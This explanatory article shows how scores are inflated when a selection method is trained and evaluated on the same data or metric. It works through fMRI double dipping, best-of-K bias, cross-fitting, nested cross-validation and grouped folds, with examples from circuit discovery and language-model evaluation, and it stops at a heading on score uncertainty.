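# Training a method on the metric that scores it: how results are inflated, the defences against leakage, and how to test them

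## What does it mean to train a method on the metric that scores it?

Many methods in statistics and machine learning pick a few items out of many, such as the genes associated with a disease, the patches of brain tissue that respond to faces, or the training examples that most improve a language model. Often a computer picks them by adjusting a rule until the chosen items score as high as possible on some measure of quality. Researchers very often use that same measure to report how good the chosen items are, and the reported score can be too high. Inflation is the reported score minus the score that the same procedure would get on new data, or on the quality that the measure stands for.

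### Keeping ten components out of 200

Suppose a system has 200 components that together carry out a task, such as answering questions that each have one right answer. An engineer wants to keep ten components and switch off the other 190. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten items out of 200, too many to try, so the engineer needs a selector, a rule that chooses *k* items out of *n*. The simplest selector gives each component one score, such as how much worse the system does when that component alone is switched off, and keeps the ten with the highest scores. A learned selector has parameters, numbers that a training procedure fits to data. It might combine several facts about each component (its features) into a single score, with training setting the weight of each feature.

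The evaluation metric is the number that finally judges the chosen set. For the engineer it is how well the system still does its task with only the chosen ten running. Write S for the chosen set, D for a collection of questions, and u(S; x) for the score on one question x: 1 if the cut-down system answers correctly, 0 if it does not. Then

U(S; D) = the average of u(S; x) over all questions x in D.

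The D matters as much as the S, since the same ten components will score a little differently on different collections of questions.

The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to increase. It can be U itself, measured on a set of training questions. Often it is a surrogate objective, a smooth substitute for U, because U jumps whenever a component enters or leaves the set, and gradient descent, the usual training method, needs a slope to follow. Held-out data are questions used only for scoring, not for fitting the selector or choosing between versions of it.

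The example is a small version of circuit discovery, a line of research in mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers choose one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right person's name, and look for its circuit, the few internal parts and connections that produce it. To test a candidate circuit, they keep it unchanged, overwrite the rest of the network with the values it would take on an altered input (one with the names swapped, for instance), and measure how strongly the network still prefers the right answer.

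Researchers first did this by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) described the common workflow and automated the search for the circuit. A typical pipeline now scores every part and then selects a subset, as the engineer's selector does, according to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The size is realistic too, since Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts 144 attention heads and twelve other processing layers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a test bed. If the search is over the connections between these parts, though, there are roughly 32,000 candidates.

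The metric in this field is usually some form of faithfulness. In the version that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, adopted, m(S) is the network's margin in favour of the right answer over a wrong one when only the parts in S are intact, and

faithfulness = (m(S) − m(no parts)) / (m(all parts) − m(no parts)).

If the full network has a margin of 4.0, overwriting everything lowers the margin to 0.5, and the ten chosen parts bring it back to 3.3, then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A value of 0 means the chosen parts recover none of the lost margin, and a value of 1 means they recover all of it.

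### What training and scoring can share

Suppose the engineer has 400 questions and sets aside 100 of them for scoring. Training and scoring can still have several things in common:

- Examples. Some of the 100 scoring questions may be copies of training questions, or the engineer may have skipped the split altogether. In medical data the same patient may turn up on both sides.
- Features. If the selector works from each component's average activity, and the engineer computed that average over all 400 questions, the selector's inputs already carry a trace of the 100.
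- Labels, which here are the right answers. The damage from switching off a component depends on which answers count as right. Computing it over all 400 questions therefore passes the answers to the scoring questions into training.
- The metric. Training maximises U and the final report gives U, even if no question appears twice.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "data leakage" when such information enters training unintentionally. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, review earlier classifications of leakage, whose categories include overlapping examples, preprocessing done on all the data at once, and features that give away the label. They argue that another common category, a researcher's repeated use of the test set, is biased evaluation and not leakage, because no knowledge flows from the test set back into training. The distinction is sound, but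 it does not help the engineer much, because picking the best of twenty selectors by their scores on the 100 questions raises the winner's score whether or not it counts as leakage.

Shared examples, features and labels all lead to same-data circularity, in which the examples that fitted or chose the selector also score it. For example, a newspaper might rank 200 investment funds by last year's return, list the top ten, and print their average return for that year as a guide to what readers can expect. Some of the ten did well because of good managers and some because of luck, but the newspaper treats the whole average as the managers' skill.

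### Double dipping in brain imaging

The best-known warning against this comes from neuroscience. A functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan records activity in roughly 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, and researchers nearly always select some of them for closer analysis. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, *Nature Neuroscience*, May 2009) gave the name "double dipping" to using the same data set both to choose what to analyse and to analyse it.

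Their main demonstration used real scans. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects from different categories and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers tested whether they could identify the category and the task from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Using all the scanning runs, they selected every voxel in the region that showed a significant difference between any two conditions. Then they split the data in the approved way, with odd-numbered runs for training and even-numbered runs for testing, and matched each test pattern to the more similar of two training patterns. Accuracy was above 90% for both category and task, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

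Then they fed numbers from a random generator through the same steps and got equivalent results. Random data hold no information about pictures or tasks, so the accuracy had to come from the procedure. Among many random voxels, a few will by luck differ between conditions in the same way in the odd and the even runs, and a search over all the runs finds them. Splitting the runs afterwards didn't remove this bias, because the voxels had already been chosen using the test runs. When the researchers chose the voxels from data independent of the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, task accuracy also fell to chance, so that apparent finding came from the voxel selection. Category accuracy dropped to about 75% but stayed significant, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

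Strict statistics at the selection stage do not remove the problem. The same researchers simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by contrasting A with D, correcting properly for multiple tests, and then tested it for a difference between A and B. A valid test at the 5% level should give a false positive in about 5 of 100 runs, but theirs gave one in 20. The selected region was in the right place, but its edges included voxels where noise happened to raise the response to A.

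Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them (42%) and could not tell for another 20. They did not conclude that the 57 were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not rest on the distorted analysis and they had no way to measure how bad each distortion was.

Their remedy was to select on one part of the data and analyse another, unless the researcher can show that the selection criterion has no bearing on the result (choosing a region by anatomy alone usually qualifies). The two parts must have independent noise. Splitting a scan into odd and even time points doesn't achieve this, because noise at one time point carries over into the next. Splitting by whole runs is safer. For the engineer, the rule means choosing the ten components without using the 100 scoring questions at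 all, including in the features.

### Why maximising the metric can be fair

Once the data are split, Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out, the selection criterion may be related to the final test statistic or "even identical with" it. Maximising the metric is no fault in itself, and a little arithmetic shows why. Every set S has a true score U\*(S), its average over all the questions the system could ever meet. On any particular collection, luck moves the measured score up or down:

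U(S; D) = U\*(S) + luck(S, D).

For a set fixed in advance, the luck averages out to zero over many random collections. But training looks for the set with the highest total on the training questions, and either a high true score or good luck can put a set on top, so winners tend to have been lucky. Say two sets both have a true score of 0.70, and the training questions happen to put one at 0.74 and the other at 0.67. The engineer keeps the first, and reporting 0.74 overstates its true score by 0.04. With quadrillions of sets to choose from, the winner's luck can be far greater. The winner's luck on new questions had no influence on the choice, so its expected score on them is its true score, 0.70 in this example, however hard the training optimised U.

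Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarises the resulting convention as "Anything goes on the training set", with the test set used for ranking. The benchmark that Mueller and colleagues built for circuit discovery follows this convention. Each task has training examples for finding circuits, validation examples for tuning, a public test set, and a private test set that entrants never see. Entrants upload their circuits for scoring. In the name-completion task, the private set includes names and objects that are absent from the public training and test data, so it is a somewhat harder test than a new sample of the same kind of sentences.

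A fair score can still be imprecise. Arad and colleagues count 1,000 examples in the private set for the name task but only 50 for a multiple-choice task. On 50 right-or-wrong questions, a set with a true score of 0.70 will typically score six or seven points too high or too low. This error can go in either direction, whereas inflation only raises scores.

Same-metric circularity means fitting the selector to the metric that scores it. If the metric is only a stand-in for what the researcher wants to know, testing on new examples doesn't solve the problem. For example, American states judge schools by pupils' results on the state's own test, which gives teachers a reason to concentrate on the skills and question formats in that test. A national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), carries much lower stakes for schools and so works as a check. In Kentucky, fourth-grade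 reading scores on the state test rose sharply from 1992 to 1994, while NAEP scores fell slightly. *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reported that the Harvard education researcher Daniel Koretz called the state gains "bogus". Such gains can occur even if no pupil has seen a question in advance, and a new test of the same type would show much the same gains.

It is hard to tell how much of such a gap comes from coaching. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) compared individual questions on the Texas test and on NAEP, and found that differences in skills and format explained the faster state-test gains of fourth graders but not those of eighth graders. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimate that state tests still overstated the two-year trend on NAEP from 2009 to 2024, by about 0.05 standard deviations on average.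 They list teaching to the test, cheating and real differences in what the tests cover among the possible reasons.

Learned selectors in circuit discovery are in the same position as the schools. Khadka trained a program to prune connections under a reward for faithfulness, then measured the resulting circuits by faithfulness. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trained its selector to maximise the same margin between right and wrong answers from which the benchmark computes its score. Whether this does any harm depends on how the score is used. An engineer who wants a cheaper system that still answers the questions cares only about U, so if ten components score 0.81 on 100 new questions, 0.81 is a fair estimate. A scientist may study the same ten components to learn which parts the full system relies on. If those components produce the right answers in a way the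 full system never does, 0.81 is too high for the scientist's purpose, even though no questions leaked.

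## How large can the inflation be when nothing was learned?

Suppose the engineer tries 20 selectors and gets 20 different sets of ten components, each with a true score of exactly 0.70. The engineer tests each set on 400 questions and reports the best result. That result will almost certainly be above 0.70, and a short calculation gives the average excess.

### The best of K equal options

On right-or-wrong questions, the typical size of the luck in one score is its standard error,

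s = √(p(1 − p) / N),

where p is the true score and N the number of questions. With p = 0.70 and N = 400, s is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. With this many questions, the luck closely follows a normal distribution (the bell curve).

Start with two options. The larger of two scores equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average is right in the long run, so the excess is half the expected distance. For two independent normal errors that comes to 0.56 s, or 1.3 points. For K options, the chance that every error stays below some value is the chance for one error multiplied by itself K times. The average of the largest error follows from that:

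expected excess = s × m(K),

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, for K up to 100 million. It puts m at 1.87 for 20 options and 2.50 for 100. The best of the engineer's 20 sets therefore looks 4.3 points too good, scoring about 0.743.

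| Equal options tried | Excess with 400 questions (points) | Excess with 10,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 1.5 |

With 400 questions, increasing the number of options from 20 to 1,000 adds only about three points to the excess. Cutting the number of questions to 100 doubles the excess for the best of 20 options, to 8.6 points.

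### Shared questions and real differences

The calculation assumes independent errors, but the engineer would normally test all 20 sets on the same questions, and an easy batch raises every score. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part shared by all the sets and an independent part. The shared part averages zero and can't change which set wins, so only the independent part inflates the winning score. The expected excess therefore falls to s × √(1 − ρ) × m(K). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from 4.3 points to 2.1.

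Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured this inflation by choosing among eight configurations of one small language model. The configurations differed in the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether the model reasoned step by step. Each answered 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and its accuracy on all 4,000 was treated as the truth. They then drew small random tests from those questions 20,000 times. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winning score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each configuration got eight questions of its own, the excess was 18.9 points, about six times as large. Shorter tests explain only part of this difference, since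 a test an eighth as long has errors about 2.8 times as large. A good deal of it also arises because separate questions let some configurations draw easier ones than others, whereas shared questions cancel that luck.

The normal approximation was very close in that last case, predicting 19.0 points. It overestimates the excess when scores are near 100%, because luck can't raise them much further. For three groups of classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate, again with eight items each, it predicted an excess of nearly eight points, but the actual excess was just over two.

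Options usually differ in quality as well. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the winner's excess over its own true score as s × √(1 − λ) × m(K), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If the engineer's 20 sets differ in true score by about as much as luck moves the scores, λ is 0.5. The winner then scores about six points above the average set, three from real quality and three from luck. With enough questions, real differences outweigh luck and a truly better option wins. For this reason, *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes selection bias as mainly a small-sample problem.

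### Tuning as a search

The same thing happens when researchers tune a model's hyperparameters, the settings that stay fixed while the model trains. They try many values and keep the ones with the best score on some estimate of performance. Varma and Simon showed in 2006, using simulated data, that the winning score overstates performance. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed how large the overstatement could be.

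One study generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each from a known source, so that the true error of any model could be computed. On each data set, a classifier was tuned step by step to lower its cross-validation error, which is estimated by training on part of the data and testing on the rest. This estimate kept improving, but the true error improved only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then got worse, because further tuning only fitted chance patterns in the 64 examples. Too much tuning can therefore make the model worse as well as inflate its score.

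Having more settings to tune made this worse. A classifier with one width setting for all input features was compared on 13 standard benchmarks with a version that had a separate width for each feature. The flexible version can copy the simple one by making all its widths equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. In practice, its test error was significantly lower on only one benchmark and significantly higher on most. On the heart-disease data, its error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version, although the flexible version scored better on the criterion used for tuning.

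Cawley and Talbot also tested the common shortcut of tuning once on all the data and then running cross-validation with the settings fixed. Compared with tuning afresh inside each fold, the shortcut made the error look lower on all 13 benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.2 percentage points, with only two settings to tune. The largest gap was on the breast-cancer data, where three classifiers evaluated without the shortcut differed by only about 0.2 points, so a researcher could easily mistake the bias for a better algorithm.

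### How much it costs in practice

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports the widest measurement so far, covering 2,047 data sets, mostly from the public repository OpenML. Each data set is a table whose rows belong to one of two classes, and the median table has 1,901 rows. Roth scored models by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

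Roth ran a clean analysis and a leaky one on every data set, with the same five folds and random seed. The leaky analysis contained one deliberate error, and the effect of that error is the leaky AUC minus the clean AUC. Because each data set is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between data sets cancel out.

- Choosing a configuration by its test score added 0.040. Roth had a pool of 19 random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees. The leaky version kept the best of ten on the test data, while the clean one took a configuration at random.
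- Reporting the best of ten random seeds instead of their average added 0.045.
- Using the test data to decide when to stop training added 0.008.

The first two errors raised the score on 92% of data sets, and the third raised it on 76%. Normalising on all the data, a mistake that textbooks warn about, made almost no difference.

In a separate run with random forests, Roth varied the number of seeds. The best of five gained 0.012, the best of ten 0.016 and the best of 100 gained 0.026. The best of 100 gained 2.2 times as much as the best of five, as the normal formula predicts. But the 0.016 for ten seeds is hard to reconcile with the 0.045 for ten seeds in the main experiment, especially as logistic regression gained nothing (it reaches the same model whatever the seed). The smaller figures may be the safer guide to seed effects.

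Roth also cut the larger data sets down to different sizes:

| Rows used | Gain from best of ten configurations (AUC) | Gain from best of ten seeds (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Roth assumes that all seeds of one model have the same true AUC, so any gain from picking a seed must be luck. By this measure, luck accounts for 88% of the gain from choosing a configuration at 2,000 rows, but only 8% at 100,000. The rest comes from real differences among the algorithms. Random forests beat logistic regression on many of these tables, for example, and more data does not remove that difference. This part of the gain is not inflation, because the purpose of comparing models is to find the better one.

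The split is rough. Viakhirev and colleagues trained 16 seeds of one image classifier and found that their accuracies on 997 images differed by up to 2.4 points. Some of that spread must be chance, but the seeds may also differ in quality. Between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, the seed gain falls from 0.059 to 0.007, whereas the square-root rule predicts a fall to about 0.037. The collection of data sets also changes at that point, from 239 to 151, which may explain part of the drop.

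With only one configuration there is nothing to select, so the clean and leaky versions should agree on average. But the leaky AUC was 0.021 lower, and it was higher on only 20% of data sets. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise would not favour the clean version so consistently across 2,047 data sets. The two versions seem to differ in some other way, which probably affects the 0.040 as well.

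Roth acknowledges that the study covers only two-class tables and no neural networks, and that its leaks were planted deliberately, so accidental ones may behave differently. The clean score can also be too high if rows are linked in time or by group, because random folds then put related rows on both sides of the split. Roth therefore treats the measured differences as lower bounds. For the choice of configuration, though, some of the 0.040 is real improvement that comes from diversity among the configurations.

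### Searching 22 quadrillion sets

The engineer's learned selector chooses among 22 quadrillion sets, far more options than ten seeds provide. For normal errors, m(K) is never more than √(2 ln K), however the errors are correlated, and for 22 quadrillion options that limit is 8.7 standard errors. On 400 questions, the excess could therefore in principle reach 20 points. Even if every possible set had a true score of 0.70, the best of them might score close to 0.90.

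The actual excess will be smaller. Two sets that share nine components will give mostly the same answers, so their errors are highly correlated. The selector's form also limits the search. Suppose it ranks components by a weighted sum of two features and keeps the top ten. Only the balance between the weights matters, so each possible selector corresponds to a direction on a circle. Two components swap places in the ranking at just two points on the circle, and 200 components make 19,900 pairs, so this selector can produce at most 39,800 rankings. Even if each gave an independent score, the expected excess would be 9.6 points, about half the earlier limit. A third feature raises the maximum to about 400 million rankings, and a large neural network with many features may be able to select almost any set. The count also assumes that the features do not come from the scoring questions.

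A more general way to measure the size of a search is by how much information it takes from the data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if everything an analyst has learned from the data fits into b bits, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵇ times what it would be for an analysis fixed in advance. Naming one of the 22 quadrillion sets takes 55 bits. A related result by Russo and Zou, cited in the group's earlier paper *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), bounds the average overfitting using the mutual information between the data and the outcome, which measures how much the choice depends on the particular data. For the engineer the bound is s × √(2I), with I in natural-logarithm units. If all K options are equally likely to win, I is at most ln K and the formula gives the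 limit above. A selector that hardly responds to its training questions has a small I, and so little inflation, however many sets it could have chosen.

### Using the same test set repeatedly

So far the list of options was fixed before anyone saw a score. In practice, people use each result to decide what to try next, which can inflate the score much more.

Dwork and colleagues measured the inflation on pure noise. They generated examples with 10,000 random features each, labelled them by coin flips, and put 10,000 examples in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept a feature only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error in each. The classifier then labelled each example by a vote of the 500 strongest features. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy on coin-flip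 labels can exceed 50%.

On average, each surviving feature agrees with the holdout labels only about 0.015, or 1.5 standard errors, more than expected by chance. But across 500 features this excess adds up to 7.6, while the random spread of the total is about 22, and that ratio produces an accuracy of 63%. An analyst who picked the best from a fixed list of independent classifiers would need more than 10¹⁵⁰ of them to gain as much. Here 10,000 looks at the holdout set were enough, because the analyst combined what each look revealed. The researchers point out that cross-validation would not have helped if the analyst had used the same data to check the features and to test the final classifier.

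Their remedy is a reusable holdout, in the form of an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on both sets and compares the two values.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, blurred with a little random noise, the algorithm returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two agree.
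4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst who rarely overfits therefore learns very little about the holdout set and can keep using it. The number of allowed queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the noise experiment, with a threshold of 0.04, the method stopped the analyst from overfitting the holdout set and gave a valid estimate of accuracy. When the researchers planted a weak real signal in 20 of the features, the analyst still found a good classifier.

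With this protection, an answer on a small test can be wrong by as much as the threshold of 0.04, which is about the size of the inflation that the engineer hoped to detect. The formal guarantee requires more than a million holdout examples for 100 queries, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiments.

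## Do held-out folds remove the inflation?

Held-out folds remove the inflation that comes from shared examples, as long as every step that uses the answers runs only on the training folds. The engineer could permanently set aside 100 of the 400 questions, but a score on 100 questions has twice the standard error of a score on 400. Rotating the held-out part lets all 400 questions contribute to the score.

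### Cross-fitting

The rotation is called cross-fitting. With five folds, the engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Shuffle the 400 questions and divide them into five folds of 80.
2. Put fold 1 aside and fit the selector on the other 320 questions, computing its features from those 320 alone.
3. Let the fitted selector choose ten components, and switch off the other 190.
4. Record how many of the 80 questions in fold 1 the cut-down system answers correctly.
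5. Do the same for folds 2 to 5, fitting a new selector each time.
6. Add up the right answers and divide by 400.

Suppose the five folds give 61, 51, 57, 59 and 52 right answers. The total is 280, so the cross-fitted score is 0.70. Each selector is scored only on questions that did not influence it, so luck on the training questions does not raise the score.

### Nested cross-validation

Most selectors have settings that the engineer must choose, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. Suppose there are 20 combinations. If the engineer cross-fits all 20 and reports the highest of the 20 averages, the held-out questions have picked the winner, and the best-of-K excess comes back. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, call this shortcut flat cross-validation. Nested cross-validation avoids it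 by moving the choice of settings into an inner loop:

1. Divide the 400 questions into five outer folds of 80 and put one aside.
2. Divide the remaining 320 questions into five inner folds of 64.
3. For each of the 20 settings, cross-fit the selector on the inner folds and note its average score.
4. Take the setting with the best average and refit the selector on all 320 questions.
5. Score that selector once on the 80 questions in the outer fold.
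6. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores.

The five outer folds may well produce different settings, and nested cross-validation does not determine which one to ship. To get the final selector, the engineer runs steps 2 to 4 once more on all 400 questions.

### What the average describes

The engineer fits five selectors for scoring and a sixth for use. The reported 0.70 is the average score of the five, and the sixth has not been tested on its own on any of those questions. Wainer and Cawley describe the nested score as an estimate of the performance of the whole fitting procedure, including the tuning. Here, it estimates how well a selector performs when this procedure fits it on about 320 questions. That estimate will tend to be slightly low for a selector fitted on 400, since more data usually helps.

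*Cross-validation* (2021), by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, shows that even in a case as simple as linear regression, the cross-validated error estimates the average error of models fitted to many different data sets better than it estimates the error of the one model in hand. An engineer who needs to know how well one particular set of ten components performs therefore has to test that set on new questions.

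The five chosen sets can also differ from one another. When two components do nearly the same job, a slightly different sample of questions may change which one is chosen, with little effect on the score. This is harmless for an engineer who only wants a cheaper system, but it is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to name the components that matter, and a good cross-fitted score will not reveal it. To address this, *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) draws many random resamples of each outer training set, repeats the selection on each one, and keeps only the features selected in at least 70% of them. This check doesn't use the outer fold, so it doesn't contaminate the score.

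### Choosing inside the folds or outside them

Cross-fitting one step while doing another step on all the data is an easy mistake to make. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, measured what it costs. If a researcher trains the same neural network 50 times, the final accuracy varies a little from run to run, and this variation blurs any comparison with another network. Some of it may be predictable from the training log, for example from the error rate a third of the way through. Subtracting the predictable part would make the comparison sharper:

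adjusted accuracy = accuracy − θ × (log statistic − its mean).

If the statistic has a correlation of r with final accuracy, the best θ lowers the variance by a fraction r².

Huang trained each of three image-recognition networks 50 times on each of three data sets. Each of the nine combinations had between 672 and 1,719 candidate statistics, which Huang sorted into five families, such as validation results and gradient sizes. Huang looked for the best statistic in each family, which made 45 cases. When Huang chose the statistic using all 50 runs and cross-fitted only θ, the adjustment reduced the variance in 44 of the 45 cases. When Huang chose both the statistic and θ using the 40 or so runs in the training folds, the adjustment increased the variance in 39 of the 45.

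Chance correlations explain most of the reversal. Across 40 runs, a statistic unrelated to accuracy will typically have a correlation of about 0.16 with it, positive or negative. The strongest of 200 such statistics will reach about 0.45, so r² is 0.2 and the adjustment seems likely to cut the variance by a fifth. On new runs the correlation is gone, but the formula still subtracts a multiple of the statistic, which adds noise. This raises the variance by the same fraction, r², so the expected cut of a fifth becomes an increase of a fifth. On ResNet-18, one of the three networks, searching the whole log raised the variance by 28.5% to 41.1%. Picking the statistic on all 50 runs, the same error as choosing voxels from all the scanning runs, hides this increase because the chosen statistic is one whose correlation happens to hold in the held-out runs too.

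Training logs may still be useful, because the 39 failures came from one procedure, which searched hundreds of candidates using only 40 runs. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, another of the networks, the same search inside the folds cut the variance by 13% to 34%, so some of its signals were strong enough to find. Huang also tried a single statistic fixed in advance, the validation loss a third of the way through training. It reduced the variance in five of the nine combinations and never raised it by more than 5.8%.

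Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found a smaller version of the same effect in prompt optimisation, where a program writes many candidate instructions for a language model, tests them on validation data and returns the one it judges best. They tested whether the programs were discarding better prompts than the ones they returned. The task was to recognise toxic comments in six languages, scored by accuracy in the worst language, with toxic and harmless comments weighted equally. They scored every usable candidate from 12 optimisation runs (5 to 17 per run) on up to 1,000 test comments.

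The best candidate in each run beat the returned prompt by 0.021 on average. That figure could not have been negative, because the returned prompt was one of the candidates. For the cross-fitted estimate, Marchenko and Somov picked the best candidate on half of the test comments and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half. They repeated this in both directions for 200 random splits. The advantage fell to −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to +0.011. They had predicted at least 0.02 before collecting the data.

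This estimate tends to slightly understate how much a perfect judge would gain. Half the comments are a poorer guide than all of them, so the candidate picked on one half will often not be the truly best one. One run also kept most of its advantage, which fell only from 0.068 to 0.047, although the result was not distinguishable from chance in a test that allowed for the selection (p = 0.15).

### Related records in different folds

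Shuffling works only if the records are independent of one another. In *Scoring Without the Engine*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) describe getting this wrong in their own work on AI search engines, which answer a question and cite web pages. For each question, they wanted to predict how prominently an engine would cite each candidate page, and they measured success by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect match).

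Their data had 819 records, each pairing one question with one engine, and they split them into folds at random. But there were only 229 different questions, and 150 of them appeared under two or more engines. The same question, with the same candidate pages, could therefore be in the training folds under one engine and in the test fold under another. Since engines tend to cite the same pages, a model could score well by recognising pages it had already seen.

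A test model exposed the error. It saw only the text of each page and not the question, so it had little chance of predicting which page suits which question. It still scored 0.485, four times as much as a fixed formula based on the same kind of information. Bajemon and Rochet then put all records of a question into the same fold and ran everything again:

| Model | Records split at random | Questions kept together |
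|---|---|---|
| Flexible model, page text only | 0.485 | 0.065 |
| Flexible model, with simple word-matching features added | 0.533 | 0.202 |
| Flexible model, all features | 0.572 | 0.363 |
| Linear model | 0.401 | 0.379 |
| Ready-made relevance model, no fitting | 0.393 | 0.393 |

The linear model lost little because it has few ways to memorise a page, and the ready-made model lost nothing because it never trained on these records. Random folds also made the word-matching features seem almost as good as the full set, which was ahead by 0.16 with proper folds.

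Roth planted copies of test rows in the training data and also found that the leak helped a more flexible model more. With 5% copies, the leak raised the AUC of a decision tree, which can memorise individual rows, by 0.011 more than that of logistic regression. With 30% copies, the difference was 0.064.

The remedy is to group related records and keep each group in one fold. For the engineer, a group might be all questions generated from one template or about one document. The right grouping depends on what will be new when the selector is used. Bajemon and Rochet also tested whether their model worked for an engine it had never seen. Leaving out only the engine gave an average of 0.600, but the model had still trained on the same questions under other engines. Leaving out both the engine and its questions gave 0.318, the relevant figure for a new engine answering new questions.

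Time can link records too. Roth compared random folds with training on earlier rows and testing on later ones, keeping the training sets the same size. On 14 data sets with real timestamps, random folds gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, though only eight showed an effect in that direction. On 92 sets of currency prices, where past prices should be of little use for predicting future ones, the difference was −0.006. The inflation therefore depends on the data, and many data sets show none.

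### A threshold chosen on the pooled scores

Even after cross-fitting, a final decision based on every record's score can introduce leakage. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, studied small language models that answer a mathematics question five times and take a majority vote. Voting takes five times as much computation as answering once, so they trained a gate that predicts from the first answer whether a vote is worthwhile. Five-fold cross-fitting gave each of 400 questions a score from a gate that had not trained on it. They then used all 400 scores to choose the threshold that skipped the most votes while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of always voting.

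The gates kept between 98.1% and 98.8% of the accuracy, depending on the language model. These figures mostly reflect the rule for choosing the threshold, which required at least 98%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the result "mildly optimistic" by an amount they cannot measure with 400 questions. They add that the rule picks the point where the accuracy has only just passed the limit, which is the worst place to reuse an estimate. The bias is probably modest, since the threshold is a single number. Chance matters more, because the 95% intervals around these figures have lower ends between 76% and 86%.

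The engineer would make the same mistake by cross-fitting the selector, plotting the pooled score for every number of components from five to 20, and reporting the best point on the curve. The number of components is also a setting, so it should be chosen in the inner loop. Choosing it for fold 1 from the scores already computed for folds 2 to 5 is better than using all five, but it still leaks information, because the selectors that produced those scores were trained on fold 1.

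### Using the same folds throughout development

Nested cross-validation can repeat only the choices that the engineer has written into it. Suppose the engineer runs it, sees 0.66, drops a feature, changes the training objective, runs it again and sees 0.69. After 30 such rounds the code may contain no leak, but the engineer has used scores on the 400 questions to make choices, much as Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst used the holdout set. Drawing new random folds does not help, because the method is still scored on the same questions, with the same quirks.

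Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Roth points to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original recipe, and every model scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Roth thinks years of reuse had inflated the old scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, because the models that did best on the old test set also did best on the new one. If reuse had been the main cause, the models most closely tuned to the old photographs should have lost their lead.

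The engineer has 400 questions, while ImageNet has tens of thousands of test photographs, so the engineer has less room for error. The safest course is to set aside some questions before development starts, score only the final selector on them, once, and report how many versions came before it. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues is an alternative when data are plentiful.

### How uncertain the score is

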